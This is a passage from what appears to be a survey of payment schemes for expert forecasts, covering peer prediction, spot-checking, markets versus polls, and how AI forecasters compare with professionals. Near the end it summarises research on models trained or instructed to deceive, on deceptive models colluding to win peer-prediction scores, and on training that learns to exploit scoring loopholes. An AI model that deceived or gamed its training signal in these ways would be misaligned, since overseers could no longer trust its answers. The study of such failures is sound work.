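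In the example from the discussion of targets, two experts with rising costs supply 4/3 and 2/3 units of precision at the first best. The first receives 0.52 minus 0.20 times the squared difference between their observations, and the second receives 0.15 minus 0.05 times that squared difference. On average they receive 0.074 and 0.037, exactly what their work costs. The principal's total is 0.444, the same as when she could watch them work.

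Unlike this mechanism, COPE doesn't require the principal to know in advance how each expert's accuracy rises with effort, but it does require the outcome to become known.

The mechanism also assumes that experts never invent data. Suppose the first expert in the example does no work and reports the prior mean. The squared difference from an honest peer's observation then averages 2.5, and the expert expects to gain 0.02 instead of breaking even. The principal can prevent this by converting each expert's observation into a posterior mean before scoring it, and raising *d* and *c* to match. But if both experts report the prior mean, they agree perfectly and collect the full *c*, which under the original payments is six times what honest experts receive. Shnayder and colleagues also point out that the mechanism is vulnerable to collusion.

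The version of Papakonstantinou and colleagues' auction that scores each expert against the others' reports carries the same risk, because those reports are informative only if the other experts did the work.

### Bonuses for passing a threshold

Limited liability made agreement expensive on a single question, but pooling many questions can remove most of the extra cost. Suppose an expert researches 100 independent yes/no questions at $90 each, and the principal pays a fixed bonus if at least 65 of the answers match an honest peer's. An honest expert succeeds about 77% of the time, and one who guesses throughout succeeds less than 0.2% of the time. A bonus of about $11,700 covers the $9,000 of research. The average payment is only slightly more than $90 per question, compared with $340 for separate prizes. (Pooling would reduce the cost in the same way if she could see the outcomes.)

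Most peer-prediction rules make honesty best only for the average score, but a bonus depends on the whole distribution of scores. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with correlated agreement and two questions. An expert gets the lowest possible score only by giving two different answers that both disagree with the peer's. An expert who wants above all to avoid that score can give the same answer twice.

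They therefore look for rules under which honesty gives an expert at least as good a chance as any other strategy of reaching every possible score. One solution is to pay in lottery tickets, as for risk-averse experts. But if the principal holds a single lottery for the whole set of questions, she loses the benefit of averaging. For simple agreement on 100 questions, the payment then responds to effort, relative to its noise, only a tenth as strongly as it would with averaging.

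The paper's better solution, *enforced agreement*, fixes how many times each answer can appear. For 100 questions, the principal might require 50 "yes" and 50 "no" answers. If an expert says "yes" 60 times, the principal changes ten of them to "no" at random and then counts how many of the expert's answers match the peer's. An honest expert loses a few matches to these changes. Experts who all say "yes" to everything get exactly 50 matches, which is too few to earn the bonus. Honesty gives an expert the best chance of reaching any threshold for the bonus, but only when each question has two possible answers and the experts' signals are positively correlated.

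Zhang and colleagues used a simulation to compare the smallest total payment each scheme needed to sustain a given level of effort without ever charging a worker. The simulation had 50 workers and 500 tasks. Each worker did 50 tasks, and five workers did each task. Workers' accuracy was based on real judgments of whether chemical compounds were suitable to synthesize. Enforced agreement with a threshold bonus was consistently the cheapest, especially when the required number of each answer matched how common that answer was. Its advantage over payments proportional to the score grew with the effort the principal wanted. The simulation assumes that all workers settle on the same effort and considers only small departures from it, so it doesn't test whether they would coordinate on something else.

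### Learning how to pay while buying reports

A principal who doesn't know how accurate the experts are has to overpay to make sure they take part. In the running example, paying $250 for agreement and charging $250 for disagreement gives honest researchers who are right 80% of the time an expected $90, the least they will accept. If they are right only 75% of the time, they expect $62.50 and won't take part. Raising both amounts to $500 would keep them working as long as they are right at least about 71% of the time, but at 80% accuracy the principal would pay an expected $180 per report.

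DRAM, which stands for "distributionally robust adaptive mechanism", reduces this safety margin as the principal learns. Han and colleagues designed it for a long series of similar tasks:

1. At first, the principal buys the true answers from an outside source and pays experts for matching them.
2. She uses these honest reports to estimate how likely each expert's peer is to give each answer, given what the expert saw.
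3. She calculates peer-prediction payments that make honest work best for every pattern of beliefs close to the estimate.
4. She uses these payments for a block of tasks, updates the estimate, and repeats the process with a block twice as long and a smaller margin.

If the other experts are honest, then with high probability each expert does best by working honestly throughout. The total overpayment grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of tasks, so the overpayment per task shrinks towards zero. Han and colleagues prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, no scheme that keeps experts honest can do better in the worst case.

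They simulated three experts with accuracies of 68%, 70% and 72% on a million tasks with three possible answers. In 1,000 runs, they never found that lying or guessing would have paid an expert more than honest work. But the first stage needed true answers for roughly 100,000 tasks. Each true answer cost 3 units, compared with 0.3 for one expert's research on a task, so this stage cost about a third as much as all the research in the simulation. DRAM therefore suits very large streams of routine questions, not one-off forecasts.

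It also assumes that experts consider only the current payment. An expert who looks ahead might misreport now to make later payments more generous. Once the principal stops buying true answers, experts who all give the same answer will be paid for agreeing, and their agreement will corrupt her estimates.

### Coordinating on a cheap signal

Subtracting chance agreement removes the reward for always saying "yes", but experts can still coordinate by basing their reports on something they all see easily. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) gives the example of students grading an essay. They can all see its length and formatting at a glance, even though these features may be unrelated to its quality.

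Suppose experts in the running example say "yes" whenever the question has an even number of words and "no" otherwise. Their answers always match on a shared question but match only half the time on different questions. Under the payments of Dasgupta and Ghosh, each earns $250 without doing any research, while honest experts earn $90 and spend it all on research.

Gao and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this problem if it uses only the experts' reports and no information about how their signals arise. Such a method can't distinguish the signal the principal wants from other signals, so it can't guarantee that experts earn at least as much from honest work as they would in any other equilibrium.

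*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) proposes asking people for their own answers and also for the answers that less informed people would give. It assumes that people who know more can predict what people who know less will say. For example, when asked which American state is closest to Africa, most people guess Florida. An expert who knows it is Maine also knows that others will say Florida, so paying for agreement would encourage the expert to say Florida too.

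In their grading example, two graders who judge an essay's quality agree 58% of the time, two who judge the writing agree 82% of the time, and two who check the length always agree. The principal asks graders for all three and pays extra for agreement on quality beyond what the writing and length would predict. Graders can no longer collect the reward for quality by reporting the length. However, she has to know which signals are more valuable, or learn this from many tasks. The method seems least convincing for an open-ended forecast, where she and an honest expert may both fail to think of the easily observed signal that others are using.

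### Experts with different skills

The prize needed to motivate research also depends on the peer's skill. For an expert who is right 80% of the time, research raises the chance of agreement by 18 percentage points if the peer is equally good, but by only six if the peer is right 60% of the time. With the weaker peer, the prize must be $1,500 instead of $500. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that honest work can still be an equilibrium, but the principal has to set the prize high enough for the weakest peer an expert might face. If she knows who the good experts are, she should use them as the peers for everyone.

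When experts can state probabilities, a report can also show how strong the evidence is. Han, Ruan and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful Information Elicitation from Hybrid Crowds*, describe a payment for two such experts. If they report *p* and *r* and the prior is *μ*, each receives a multiple of

ln[*pr*/*μ* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)/(1 − *μ*)].

If the signals are independent given the outcome and both experts report honestly, the figure in square brackets is how many times more likely the two signals are to occur together than by chance. Two reports of 80% give 1.36, and reports of 80% and 20% give 0.64. If an expert reports the prior, the figure is always 1, so the expert gets ln 1 = 0. To cover $90 of research in the running example, the principal pays each expert about $418 when the two experts agree and charges each about $606 when they don't.

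The same work combines this payment with others so that experts can give probabilities while less expert people choose from a few categories. The principal has to know the prior and how each group's signals arise. Experts can still profit by coordinating, since two who both report 100% without doing any research would collect about $941 each.

### Checking some of the answers

The simplest defence against coordination is to check some answers against the truth. Suppose the principal checks a random 10% of answers after the experts have reported, and pays $3,000 for each checked answer that is right. Research raises an expert's chance of being paid from 5% to 8%, which is worth $90 to the expert on average. The principal pays an average of $240 per answer when experts do the research. Both amounts are the same as if she saw every outcome and paid $300 for each right answer, but she must also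 pay for the checks. An expert's pay doesn't depend on what other experts say, so experts gain nothing by coordinating.

Gao and colleagues prove that using peer prediction for the answers she doesn't check usually requires more checks than paying nothing for them. Suppose she can pay at most $1,000 per answer. If she pays nothing for unchecked answers, she needs to check 30% of all answers. If she pays $1,000 for agreement on unchecked answers, experts can collect it every time by coordinating on a signal that takes little effort to get. She then has to check 66% of all answers for honest work to pay as well as coordination. The result holds for every method they considered that doesn't require knowing how the signals arise.

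Dasgupta and Ghosh object that random checking is very wasteful at the scale needed, and for subjective questions there may be no truth to check. Gao and colleagues have in mind a trusted judge, such as a teaching assistant, who is unbiased but can be wrong. They used such a system for three years in a large class and found it worked well.

A hierarchy can let a few checks motivate many people. In a scheme by de Alfaro and others (2015), the principal checks only the people at the top and scores everyone else against someone in the layer above. People at the top work because of the checks, so those below them do best by working too, and so on down. In the running example, experts at the top cost $240 each and the others $340. The scheme requires everyone to know which layer they are in.

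### Partly observed outcomes

Sometimes the principal can't see the outcome but does see something related to it. Xia (2025), in *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States*, gives the example of a firm that hires a consultant to predict a product's long-term profits. The profits will take years to appear, so the firm pays the consultant according to early sales or customer satisfaction. The firm can motivate any research the consultant could do, however noisy these early measures are, as long as they carry some information that separates each possible outcome from the others. Under limited liability, the firm has to pay more when the measures are noisier.

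| What the principal compares the report with | Prize | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome | $300 | $240 |
| An indicator that is right 90% of the time | $375 | $278 |
| An honest peer, who is right 80% of the time | $500 | $340 |
| An indicator that is right 70% of the time | $750 | $465 |
| An indicator that is right 60% of the time | $1,500 | $840 |

Xia also shows that the best indicator for paying an expert may be less informative than another for some other purposes. Suppose one indicator is right 70% of the time, whether the product succeeds or fails. Another shows strong early sales for 50% of successful products and 20% of failures. Some decision makers would prefer the second indicator, but motivating an expert to do research always costs less with the first. In the running example, the best payment costs $465 with the first and $545 with the second.

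The expert must not be able to investigate the indicator directly. If a consultant's pay depends on early sales, studying the launch advertising may take less effort than studying long-term demand and still earn the payment. The principal can reduce this risk by not saying in advance which indicator she will use.

### Scoring against another panel's forecast

For questions about the distant future, the principal may have neither an outcome nor an indicator to check forecasts against. *Reciprocal scoring*, which Ezra Karger and others proposed in 2021, divides forecasters into panels and pays each person for predicting another panel's median forecast. If the other panel is trying to be accurate, the best way to predict its forecast should be to work out the right answer.

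In the running example, this works well only if the other panel is large and combines its evidence properly. As with WOMAC, an expert who believes 80% does best to report 61% if the reference is one honest peer. If the reference is a correctly combined forecast, the best report is 66% with two peers and 70% with three. It approaches 80% as the panel grows, because the combined forecast becomes almost as good as the outcome. If the reference is the median, the best report is only 68% even with a large panel, because the median will be 80% if the event is going to happen and 20% if it isn't.

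A principal who knows how the signals arise can convert 68% back into 80%, but she probably doesn't know this for a question about the next fifty years. If both panels have read the same books, reciprocal scoring rewards them for sharing the same mistakes, and a forecaster who has found a good reason to disagree earns more by not revealing it.

*Collective revelation*, by Goel, Reeves and Pennock (2009), avoids the shading by comparing the experts' evidence instead of their forecasts. Each expert gives an estimate and says how it would change after some imaginary new data. The more evidence an expert already has, the less the estimate changes. The earlier forecaster who said 80% after seeing seven wet days in eight would say 90% after ten more days, all wet. The one who had seen 79 wet days in 98 would move only from 80% to 82%.

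The principal uses the two answers to reconstruct the expert's belief and the evidence behind it. She then uses that belief to make a prediction about the days other experts saw, and pays the expert according to how well the prediction matches the evidence she inferred from the others' answers. With at least three experts, honesty is a strict equilibrium, and she can combine all the evidence as if everyone had shown her their records.

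This question is less sensitive to rounding than the earlier one about whether two days will be alike. If the second forecaster rounds 81.8% to 82%, the principal infers 88 days instead of 98. But forecasters still have only a tiny incentive to be truthful about how much evidence they have. On a one-dollar scale, a forecaster who has seen eight days and claims to have seen 98 loses less than a fiftieth of a cent on average.

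Goel and colleagues say their strictest assumption by far is that the experts' evidence is independent. In their example, someone tosses three coins, and Alice and Bob each see two of them. Both honestly report one head and one tail. If the coin they both saw was a head, the other two are tails, and if it was a tail, the other two are heads. The principal can't tell which from their reports.

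## Testing the scheme on people and on AI models

The payments in the earlier examples depend on figures that a principal has to guess, such as what research costs and how often a signal is right. They also depend on experts responding to incentives as the theory predicts. The principal can check both by running a pilot before committing to a scheme.

### Running a pilot

Suppose the principal in the yes/no example wonders whether the $300 prize for naming the right side is worth the trouble. It costs her $240 on average, so she could pay a flat $240 instead. To compare the two, she

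1. chooses questions whose outcomes will appear within a few weeks,
2. divides the experts into two groups at random and keeps the groups apart,
3. gives both groups the same questions,
4. records every report, the time each expert spent and what she paid each one,
5. combines each group's reports with the same aggregation rule, and
6. compares the two losses question by question.

Testing on questions that have already resolved is quicker, but it works only if the experts can't know or look up the answers. For an AI model, the outcomes must come after its training data ends, and its searches must return nothing newer than the question.

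If the theory is right, the experts on a flat fee do no research and report 50%, for an expected loss of 0.25. The experts offered the prize do the research, and the principal reads each "yes" as 80% and each "no" as 20%, for an expected loss of 0.16. At $3,000 per unit of loss, her total is $990 with the flat fee and $720 with the prize.

She can't learn much from one question, because the difference in loss has a standard deviation of 0.24. With one expert in each group, she needs about 56 questions, which cost about $27,000, for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Detecting a difference a third as large would take nine times as many questions. She can learn sooner from the time experts spend and the spread of their reports, because neither depends on the outcomes. If one group spends two minutes on each question and always reports 50%, she can stop paying it.

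After this first comparison, she can run the stored reports through other aggregation rules at no extra cost. An unsuitable rule can make a good payment look bad. For example, if she took the answers to the prize question literally, as 100% or 0%, their loss would be 0.20 instead of 0.16. She should fit any weights on one set of questions and measure the loss on another.

Metaculus took several useful precautions in its spring 2026 tournament, which compared AI forecasting bots with ten professional forecasters. It hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It picked the bot team using questions the professionals didn't answer, then compared the teams on 99 questions both had answered, so luck on the selection questions couldn't inflate the bots' result. It also ranked entrants by total score instead of average score, because a bot can get a high average by getting lucky on a few questions.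 Even with 99 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between the teams was about seven points wide.

### What failures look like

Most failures leave a pattern in the reports, but each pattern has more than one possible cause.

| Pattern | Possible causes | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Reports bunched at the prior | Experts did no research, or they are shading their reports to avoid risk | Shaded reports are still higher for events that happen |
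| Reports bunched at 0% and 100% | The payment isn't proper, experts are competing for a single prize, or they are overconfident | Move a random half of the experts to separate quadratic scores. Only overconfidence should remain |
| Identical reports from different experts | Copying, collusion or shared sources | Keep the experts apart and ask for their sources |
| Reports just past a decision threshold | Experts have a stake in the decision | Keep the threshold secret for some questions |
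| Reports close to a published forecast | Experts are copying it | Pay only for improvement on that forecast |
| Missing reports on hard questions | Experts are protecting their averages | Give missing reports a standard score |

The running example gives some benchmarks. If cautious experts report 63% when they believe 80%, the events they rate at 63% will still happen 80% of the time, so the principal can correct the reports. She can't correct the reports of idle experts who say 50%, because those reports contain no information. Two experts with independent signals should agree on about 68 questions in 100, give or take five, so agreement on 85 would suggest that they share a source or are copying.

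Extreme reports from AI models may be honest mistakes. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, recalibrating bots' forecasts improved their Brier score by 0.016 on yes/no questions. In a survey of bot makers, setting upper and lower limits on forecasts was the practice that best separated the stronger winners from the weaker ones.

### Markets against scored polls

The best field evidence on people comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) covers two seasons, in which more than 2,400 people forecast 261 events after being randomly assigned to prediction markets or prediction polls. People in the markets traded with each other and were ranked by earnings. People in the polls stated probabilities, alone or in teams, and were ranked by Brier score.

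The result depended on the aggregation rule. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts in both seasons. But the team polls beat the markets once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then recalibrated the combined forecast. The polls' advantage was largest at the start of long questions.

*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared team polls with markets that used Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule. It also compared ordinary forecasters with an elite group who had finished in the top 2% in an earlier season. Each ordinary crowd had about 400 people, and each elite crowd had 120 to 140. The table gives Brier scores on 136 questions, on the original 0-to-2 scale, where lower is better.

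| Forecast | Ordinary crowd | Elite crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Plain average of team polls | 0.228 | 0.166 |
| Weighted and extremized team polls | 0.203 | 0.156 |

For the ordinary crowd, the market was again more accurate than the plain average and less accurate than the weighted one. With the better aggregation rule, polls led markets by about 0.015 overall, which wasn't statistically significant. Part of that lead came from extremizing, which the researchers had applied only to the polls. When they extremized the elite market's prices by the amount that had worked best in the previous season, its score improved from 0.173 to 0.161, which removed about 70% of its gap with the polls.

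The choice of forecasters mattered about three times as much as the choice between markets and polls. Elite crowds scored 0.045 better than ordinary ones, and the plain average of their polls beat the ordinary crowd's most carefully weighted forecast. Two elite teams, with 24 to 28 people between them, were enough to beat it. The elite crowds were better at separating events that would happen from events that wouldn't, though they weren't better calibrated. Recalibrating a crowd's forecasts can't supply the information needed to separate those events.

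The type of market also matters. In the previous season, the researchers randomly assigned more than 1,300 people to either a market where people traded with each other or one with Hanson's automated market maker. On 147 questions, the market with the automated market maker scored 0.211, compared with 0.245 for the one without it. The market without it did worst on questions with few traders, which fits Hanson's reason for designing the rule. The difference in market type probably explains why the markets in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* fell clearly behind the polls while those in the later comparison nearly matched them.

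Polls have two advantages over markets for a principal who is still learning. Individuals' rankings correlated at 0.38 from one season to the next in polls, compared with 0.20 in markets, so poll scores are a better basis for weights. She can also recombine poll reports afterwards in any way she likes, which she can't do with a market because each trader reacts to the price that earlier traders left.

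The comparison has some weaknesses. Many elite forecasters chose for themselves whether to join the market or the polls. Poll teams could also discuss the questions while market traders worked alone, so the results don't separate the effect of teamwork from the effect of the method.

A pilot should also include a cheap statistical forecast. *Prediction Without Markets* compared markets with simpler methods on thousands of sports and film events and found that the markets were only slightly better. Two or three variables captured nearly all the predictive power. A principal with similar questions may not need experts.

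### The effect of payment on accuracy

These tournaments don't measure how payment affects accuracy, because everyone got nearly the same amount. In the later seasons, each person who made at least 25 forecasts received a $250 gift certificate, and returning participants received another $100. The markets used play money. People competed for places on a leaderboard and an invitation to join the elite group. In theory, such a contest rewards exaggerated forecasts, but the crowds were still accurate.

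If everyone qualified, the certificates cost about $360 per question for the elite polls and at least $790 for the ordinary ones. The elite polls were therefore cheaper as well as more accurate, although these figures exclude the cost of finding the elite forecasters among thousands of people over several years.

There is little direct evidence on the size and form of payments. *Crowd Prediction Systems* cites a 2004 study by Servan-Schreiber and others as evidence that markets can work without real money. The lottery-payment experiment described earlier tested honesty but not research. Neither result shows how much accuracy a principal gains by spending another dollar.

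She can estimate it by varying the prize at random. In the yes/no example, the theory predicts a sudden jump:

| Prize for naming the right side | Value of research to the expert | Does the expert do it? | Average payment | Principal's total, including errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | $45 | No | $75 | $825 |
| $300 | $90 | Yes | $240 | $720 |
| $600 | $180 | Yes | $480 | $960 |

If real experts have different costs, accuracy will rise gradually as the prize grows instead of jumping. The principal should stop raising the prize when an extra dollar of average payment saves her less than a dollar in errors. If accuracy doesn't change between $150 and $600, either the experts are working for other reasons or research doesn't help with these questions. The time they spend should show which explanation is right.

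### What payment means for an AI model

A language model can't spend money, so researchers reward it in other ways. They can use the score as a training signal, making reports like those that scored well more likely, or use it to decide how much weight the model's report gets in the final forecast.

If nobody trains the model or tells it about the payment, it will give the same answers under every payment rule. A proper scoring rule then measures the model's accuracy but doesn't give it a reason to be honest or work harder. Money can still motivate the people who build the model. Metaculus offered bot makers $50,000 in prizes in spring 2026. For the first time, none of Metaculus's own bots, which all used the same simple prompt, finished in the top ten.

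### Letting models bet on their answers

Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, use bets to set the weights. In their scheme, WALLA, each model gives a forecast and a wager, and the final forecast is the average weighted by the wagers. A model's payout is

wager × (own score − baseline score from the other models − *c* × wager),

where *c* is a constant that the principal chooses. The model's forecast affects only its own score, so an honest forecast is best whatever the others do. In the self-financed bets of Lambert and colleagues, anyone who expects to beat the average should stake as much as possible. Here the last term makes large wagers expensive, so the best wager is the model's expected lead over the baseline divided by 2*c*, or zero if it expects to trail.

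When *c* is one half, as in the experiments, the wager equals the expected lead. In the yes/no example, a model with a signal has an expected quadratic score of 0.84. If the other models have no information and report 50%, they score 0.75, so the informed model should wager 0.09 and the others nothing.

The scheme works less well when several models have equally good evidence. If two models each have an independent signal that is right 80% of the time, both have an expected score of 0.84. Neither has an expected lead, so both should wager nothing, even though their combined evidence is better than either signal alone. Averaging two reports of 80% also just gives 80%. WALLA is therefore better at finding the best-informed model than at combining evidence.

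Luo, Pennock and Wang tested the scheme on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, two of them specialised in medicine. They left the models unchanged and gave each one a small additional network, which took the model's internal state as input and learned from past payouts how much to wager. The table compares the results with a plain average and with a central system that had access to every model's internal state.

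| Test | Measure | Plain average | WALLA | Central system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical questions, where one of four copies of a model sees a relevant abstract | Accuracy | 71.7% | 87.0% | 87.8% |
| Medical exam questions, four different models | Accuracy | 76.5% | 81.2% | 82.7% |
| General knowledge questions, four different models | Accuracy | 85.2% | 86.8% | 87.1% |
| Artificial forecasting questions, where one of four copies sees the evidence | Distance from the right probabilities | 33.0 | 8.7 | 6.5 |
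| The same, with 12 copies | Distance from the right probabilities | 40.8 | 24.0 | 7.9 |

The forecasting questions are the hardest test, because the evidence often makes the informed copy less confident. Weighting the copies by confidence did worse than the plain average. Under WALLA the informed copy always made the largest wager, but with 12 copies the small wagers of the other 11 together pulled the forecast away from the right answer. On the general knowledge questions, the best single model scored 87.2%, slightly higher than WALLA or the central system.

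Overconfident models can wager too much. When the researchers calibrated all four models, WALLA's accuracy on the medical questions rose from 81.2% to 82.5%. The models' forecasts never responded to the payouts, so the experiments test only how well the wagers work as weights, and the claim that the scheme encourages honest forecasts depends on the proof.

### Using peer prediction to train models

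*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses a score in place of payment to train models on questions whose answers the trainer can't check. Several models answer the same question. To score one answer, a separate and often much smaller model estimates the probability of another model's answer before and after reading the one being scored. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the second estimate to the first. If reading the answer triples the estimated probability, the score is ln 3, or about 1.1.

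In the training experiment, the researchers first lowered the accuracy of an eight-billion-parameter model by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the scoring model had only 135 million parameters. Training on the direct judgments of a seven-billion-parameter model restored less. The researchers drew their questions from a set of 37,079 and used the correct answers only to measure the results.

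Qiu and colleagues also used the scores to tell honest models from models told to deceive. Direct judgments were worse than chance when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction worked best when the size gap was large, including gaps of more than 100 times. They suggest that a weak scoring model has to rely more on the answer it reads, so a misleading answer harms its prediction more and gets a lower score.

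As with other kinds of peer prediction, models can earn high scores by agreeing on something false. In one test with four models, the scores favoured honest answers when one model was deceptive, but favoured deceptive answers when two or three were. A smaller scoring model did better on the same mixes of honest and deceptive models. The theory covers a single model that starts deceiving on its own, not several deceiving together.

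Scores for honesty may also be poor guides to accuracy. The correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with a scoring model of half a billion parameters and −0.16 with one of seven billion. For direct judgments from a model of that size, the correlation was 0.24. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 across topics within mathematics but only 0.02 across topics within the humanities. Qiu and colleagues recommend that anyone using the method first try several scoring models on questions with known answers.

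### How AI forecasters compare with professionals

The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as professionals. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten Metaculus professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. They still did better individually, and four of the ten outscored every bot.

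The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) reports a similar result in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, and one ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and other forecasting sites. But the human forecasts dated from 2024, so the institute had to adjust for differences between the questions. Good Judgment, in *Not So Fast*, objects that the study compares improving AI systems with a fixed set of forecasts from people who worked mostly alone and rarely updated them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objection is fair. The objection doesn't apply to Wilson's result, because those professionals and bots answered the same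 questions in the same season.

A team's accuracy depends on which bots it includes. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. In the spring tournament, teams of two to ten top bots did about equally well and somewhat better than the best bot alone, while teams of 30 or more were clearly worse. Metaculus combined their forecasts on yes/no questions by taking the median, which gives weak and strong bots equal weight.

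### Which assumptions fit models better, and which fit worse

Some of the scheme's assumptions are easier to meet with models than with people. A principal who runs a model herself can see how much computing it uses and what each run costs, so she doesn't need to motivate effort or pay an information rent. Limited liability isn't a problem when the payment is a training signal or a weight, because negative scores don't cost a model money. Training that maximises the average score also comes closer to risk neutrality than most people do. A model can report 70.9% instead of rounding to 70%, although the extra digit is useful only if the model is that well calibrated.

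Pilots are also easier with AI models. The principal can run the same model on the same question under several payment descriptions, starting afresh each time so that no run influences the next. With people, she has to use different experts or different questions.

These advantages shrink when she buys forecasts from a company that runs its own model. Only the company knows its costs, and it can charge her for an expensive model while using a cheap one. She then has the same problem as when she pays an expert whose costs and effort she can't observe.

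Flaws in the payment rule also matter more when the rule is used to train a model. A person may never notice that agreeing blindly pays as well as honest work, but training tries many answers and reinforces whichever score highest. A model can therefore learn to routinely exploit a loophole that seems harmless in a small human panel.

Of the scheme's assumptions, independence of errors fits AI models worst. Models learn from much of the same text and often search the same news, and the errors of Spiro's three models were highly correlated. Models may also be given the same published forecast. *The copier line* reports that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. If several models mostly repeat that price, multiplying their odds counts it several times.

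Shared errors also undermine peer prediction. Two copies of a model can agree without communicating because they make the same mistake. Subtracting their agreement on unrelated questions doesn't correct for mistakes that vary from one question to the next. The principal can check for shared errors in a pilot by asking questions with known answers and counting how often two models give the same wrong answer.

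She may gain more by giving the models different evidence than by adding more models. In WALLA's biomedical test, a single model answered 63% of the questions correctly without the relevant abstract and 88% with it. Adding identical copies that hadn't seen the abstract would have left accuracy at 63%.
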